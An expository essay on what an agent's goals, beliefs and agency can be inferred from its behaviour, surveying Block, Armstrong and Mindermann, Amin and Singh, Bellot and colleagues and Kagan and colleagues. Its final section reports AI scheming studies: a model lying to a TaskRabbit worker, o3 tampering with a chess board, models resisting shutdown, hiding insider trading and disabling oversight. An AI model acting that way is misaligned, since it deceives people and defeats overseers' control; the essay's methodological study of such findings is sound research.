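Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour without working anything out. Its programmers have stored every conversation of that length in which the machine's part sounds like an ordinary person. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. In Block's view, the only intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

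The same trick works for intention, because in principle someone could write out a whole policy as a table. Suppose a table copies a robot that plans how to keep a room warm, including what the robot does in every history where it learns that an engineer has replaced the heater with a cooler. The table would pass the tests of Heyes and Dickinson and of Kenton and colleagues, because those tests change only the system's surroundings. Even an observer who looked inside might not notice the difference. The machine's internal state is its place in the table, which records the whole history, so the observer could assign to each place the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that history. If the robot's actions were the best ones for those beliefs, the table would also meet Biehl and Virgo's conditions.

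One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need replies to 10^90 sequences, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that could exist would have to produce this behaviour from something far shorter than a table, so rich behaviour is good evidence of rich processing. This is a good defence of behavioural tests but a weaker one of behavioural definitions, because it treats behaviour as evidence of something else. Smaller tables also already exist. Chess programs use them to play endings with seven or fewer pieces perfectly, and to an opponent this looks like a determined effort to win.

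### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and wants to infer that person's goals. They explain the policy by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that policy.

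Suppose a mouse can go to a piece of cheese or to an empty corner, and always goes to the cheese.

| Value of cheese | Value of corner | How the mouse chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the best option | Goes to the cheese |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the worst option | Goes to the cheese |
| 0 | 0 | Goes to the cheese whatever it is worth | Goes to the cheese |

A mouse that perfectly pursues cheese behaves just like one that hates cheese but always does the worst possible job of avoiding it. Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish them, because both will follow it. Orseau and colleagues' formula has the same problem, since it gave a thermostat wired backwards the same score as a working one.

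Simplicity gives the observer little basis for choosing among these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. By this standard, the explanation that the mouse hates cheese is about as simple as the explanation that it loves cheese, since the two programs differ only by a couple of minus signs. The third explanation is also close to the simplest possible, because every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and this one adds almost nothing to that.

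Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that an explanation people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity could therefore lead the observer away from the right explanation. The result holds for any programming language that can express steps like reversing a sign in a few symbols, but not for every language, since one could have a very short code for the right explanation.

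Both explanations predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, but someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which is right before deciding whether to give it cheese or take the cheese away.

Nobody seriously believes that the mouse hates cheese, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about likely goals and mistakes, and that these don't come from observing behaviour. For the mouse, we need only assume that animals usually do better than chance at getting what they want, as natural selection would lead us to expect. But a man who buys cigarettes every morning may enjoy smoking or may be failing to give it up, and we can't tell which from the same assumption.

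### Choosing where to watch

An observer can learn much more if she can assume that the agent acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) makes this assumption and also lets her choose the environments in which the agent acts. Suppose the agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y* a little and pass through it when this doesn't lengthen the path. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* instead when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, then it must value *y*, and she can start to work out how much.

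An observer who could decide where every action leads would need few experiments to measure how much an agent values each state. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, then pairs up the winners, and continues until only the best state is left. She finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. If the agent accepts the gamble when its chance of the best state is 50% but not when it is 25%, the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each further experiment halves this range for all the states at once. With 16 states, she needs four experiments to find the best, four to find the worst and seven to measure the rest to within 0.01.

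Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to be as informative as possible, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random.

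These results hold only if the agent acts optimally in every new environment and its rewards stay the same throughout. Even then, the observer can't discover the units or the zero point of the reward, but these don't affect behaviour. She also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and just happened to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the optimality condition. If the mouse that hates cheese and always takes the worst option went through the procedure, the observer would infer the opposite of its real values, and no further maze would reveal the mistake.

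### Bounds on behaviour in new situations

Even if the observer knows an agent's goal and can rely on it to choose well, she may not know what it will do somewhere new, because that depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far its past behaviour narrows this down. They make three assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, which includes its own decisions and a utility between 0 and 1 that the observer can see.
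- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model.
- The model is "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in the environment where the observer collected her data.

A grounded model can still be wrong about why things happen. In one example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well. Blood pressure has two levels, A and B. Four in ten patients are at level A, where treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Hospitals now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at level A.

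The data don't show that treatment 1 is better, although it appears to be, because they cover only patients who were at level A without the drug, and these patients may differ from the others in unrecorded ways. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level A, so treatment 1 could work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. In the system's model, treatment 1 may be better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues construct a model that fits all the data, in which treatment 0 works for 80% of patients and treatment 1 for only 40%. The observer can't tell whether the system has such a model, so she can't rule out either choice.

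She could rule out a treatment only by showing that the other is better in every model that fits the data. The other treatment's lowest possible lead, shown in the table, would have to be above 0.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest lead of treatment 1 | Lowest lead of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
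| It pursues a substitute goal, met in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The bounds are narrower if the new situation was common in the old data. By the same arithmetic, if more than two thirds of the original patients had been at level A, with the same success rates there, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Data from several environments and knowledge of what causes what also narrow the bounds. The bounds are conservative because they cover every model that fits the data, however contrived, but a safety guarantee requires this.

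An observer cannot determine some of a system's beliefs from its behaviour, however long she watches. Suppose she wants to know whether the system believes that the same decision would have turned out differently for a patient if that patient had been of the other sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that the answer "no difference" is consistent with any record of behaviour, so she could never show from behaviour that the system regarded its decisions as unfair in this sense.

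### Fixed rules and changing rules

Kagan and colleagues also think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, partly because luck can hide ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses. They instead sort systems into three classes by how they turn input (I) into a response (R). The formulas below leave out random noise.

| Class | Formula | Description | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
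| I | R_t = α_t I_t | Scales its input and has no memory | Simple reflexes, on/off thermostats |
| II | R_t = T[I_t] | Transforms its input by a fixed rule and may use memory | "Bang-bang" thermostats, memristors |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t], T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t) | Changes its rule through its own activity | Biological and recurrent artificial neural networks |

(A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it.) They consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency.

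Thermostats appear in both of the lower classes, although engineers commonly use "bang-bang" to mean on/off. One possible difference is memory. If a thermostat switches on below 18 degrees and off above 21, then at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last. But even the simplest thermostat doesn't fit the formula for Class I. Under that formula, an observer can work out the input from the output, but knowing that a thermostat is on isn't enough to work out the room's temperature. In Kagan and colleagues' simulation of a Class I thermostat, the switch follows a clock and the input has no effect.

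The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on what counts as a rule. In the formula for Class III, G never changes. If we count T_t as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows one fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The word "policy" in Kenton and colleagues' test was ambiguous in the same way when a network's weights were frozen. Kagan and colleagues detect the difference by feeding a system a repeating signal and plotting its output against its input. Memory produces a loop, and a changing rule makes the loop drift. This test uses only inputs and outputs, so a long enough table like Block's would pass it too.

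Kagan and colleagues believe that two systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, whether they consist of neurons or silicon. They add that the two systems may still differ in moral status, which depends on their other properties and, on the usual view, requires consciousness. A culture of neurons and a chip could both belong to Class III, and whether either mattered morally would still be an open question.

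### Reading too much and too little into behaviour

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted everything that Nim and his trainers signed. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs begging for an orange, had no grammar.

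In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the studies of AI "scheming" available in mid-2025 and saw the same mistakes in this research. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want.

They object to the use of anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

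Many studies also lack a suitable control. In one, researchers had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that result, but the researchers also counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, which may just have been bad moves. Other experimenters tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version with the same structure, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the original result may show only that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

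Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to some researchers' use of mental vocabulary, such as saying that a model "knows" it is being evaluated because it can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. A network that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a language model to an actor, since we learn little about what an actor wants by watching him betray his friends on stage.

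Researchers who study scheming can reply that they often need to show only that a behaviour is possible. The study of a model that traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager describes itself as an existence proof. One case of a model disabling its own oversight is a good reason for precautions, even though one sign for a swan doesn't establish that a chimpanzee has language. The comparison with an actor also fails once a model has access to real tools, because its emails reach real people whatever part it is playing. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models could scheme, and they note that more studies now include controls. The reply justifies precautions, but researchers still need controls to find out how often a model behaves like this, or why.

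Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, uses "liberalism" for the error of attributing mental properties to things that lack them, and "chauvinism" for the error of denying them to things that have them. Both errors are equally easy to make. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, points out that we judge even other people's minds by what they do, since we can't be them to check. If behaviour is enough for people, someone who rejects the same evidence from a machine needs a better reason than that the machine is made differently. Summerfield and colleagues recommend preferring simpler explanations to complicated mental ones, but the simpler explanation is sometimes that the system has a goal, as with AlphaGo's policy network.

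An observer could make either error with Nim's 16 signs. They were poor evidence of grammar but may have been good evidence that he wanted an orange. Terrace could have tested this in much the same way that psychologists test rats, by letting Nim eat as many oranges as he liked and seeing whether he stopped asking for them but went on asking to be tickled.
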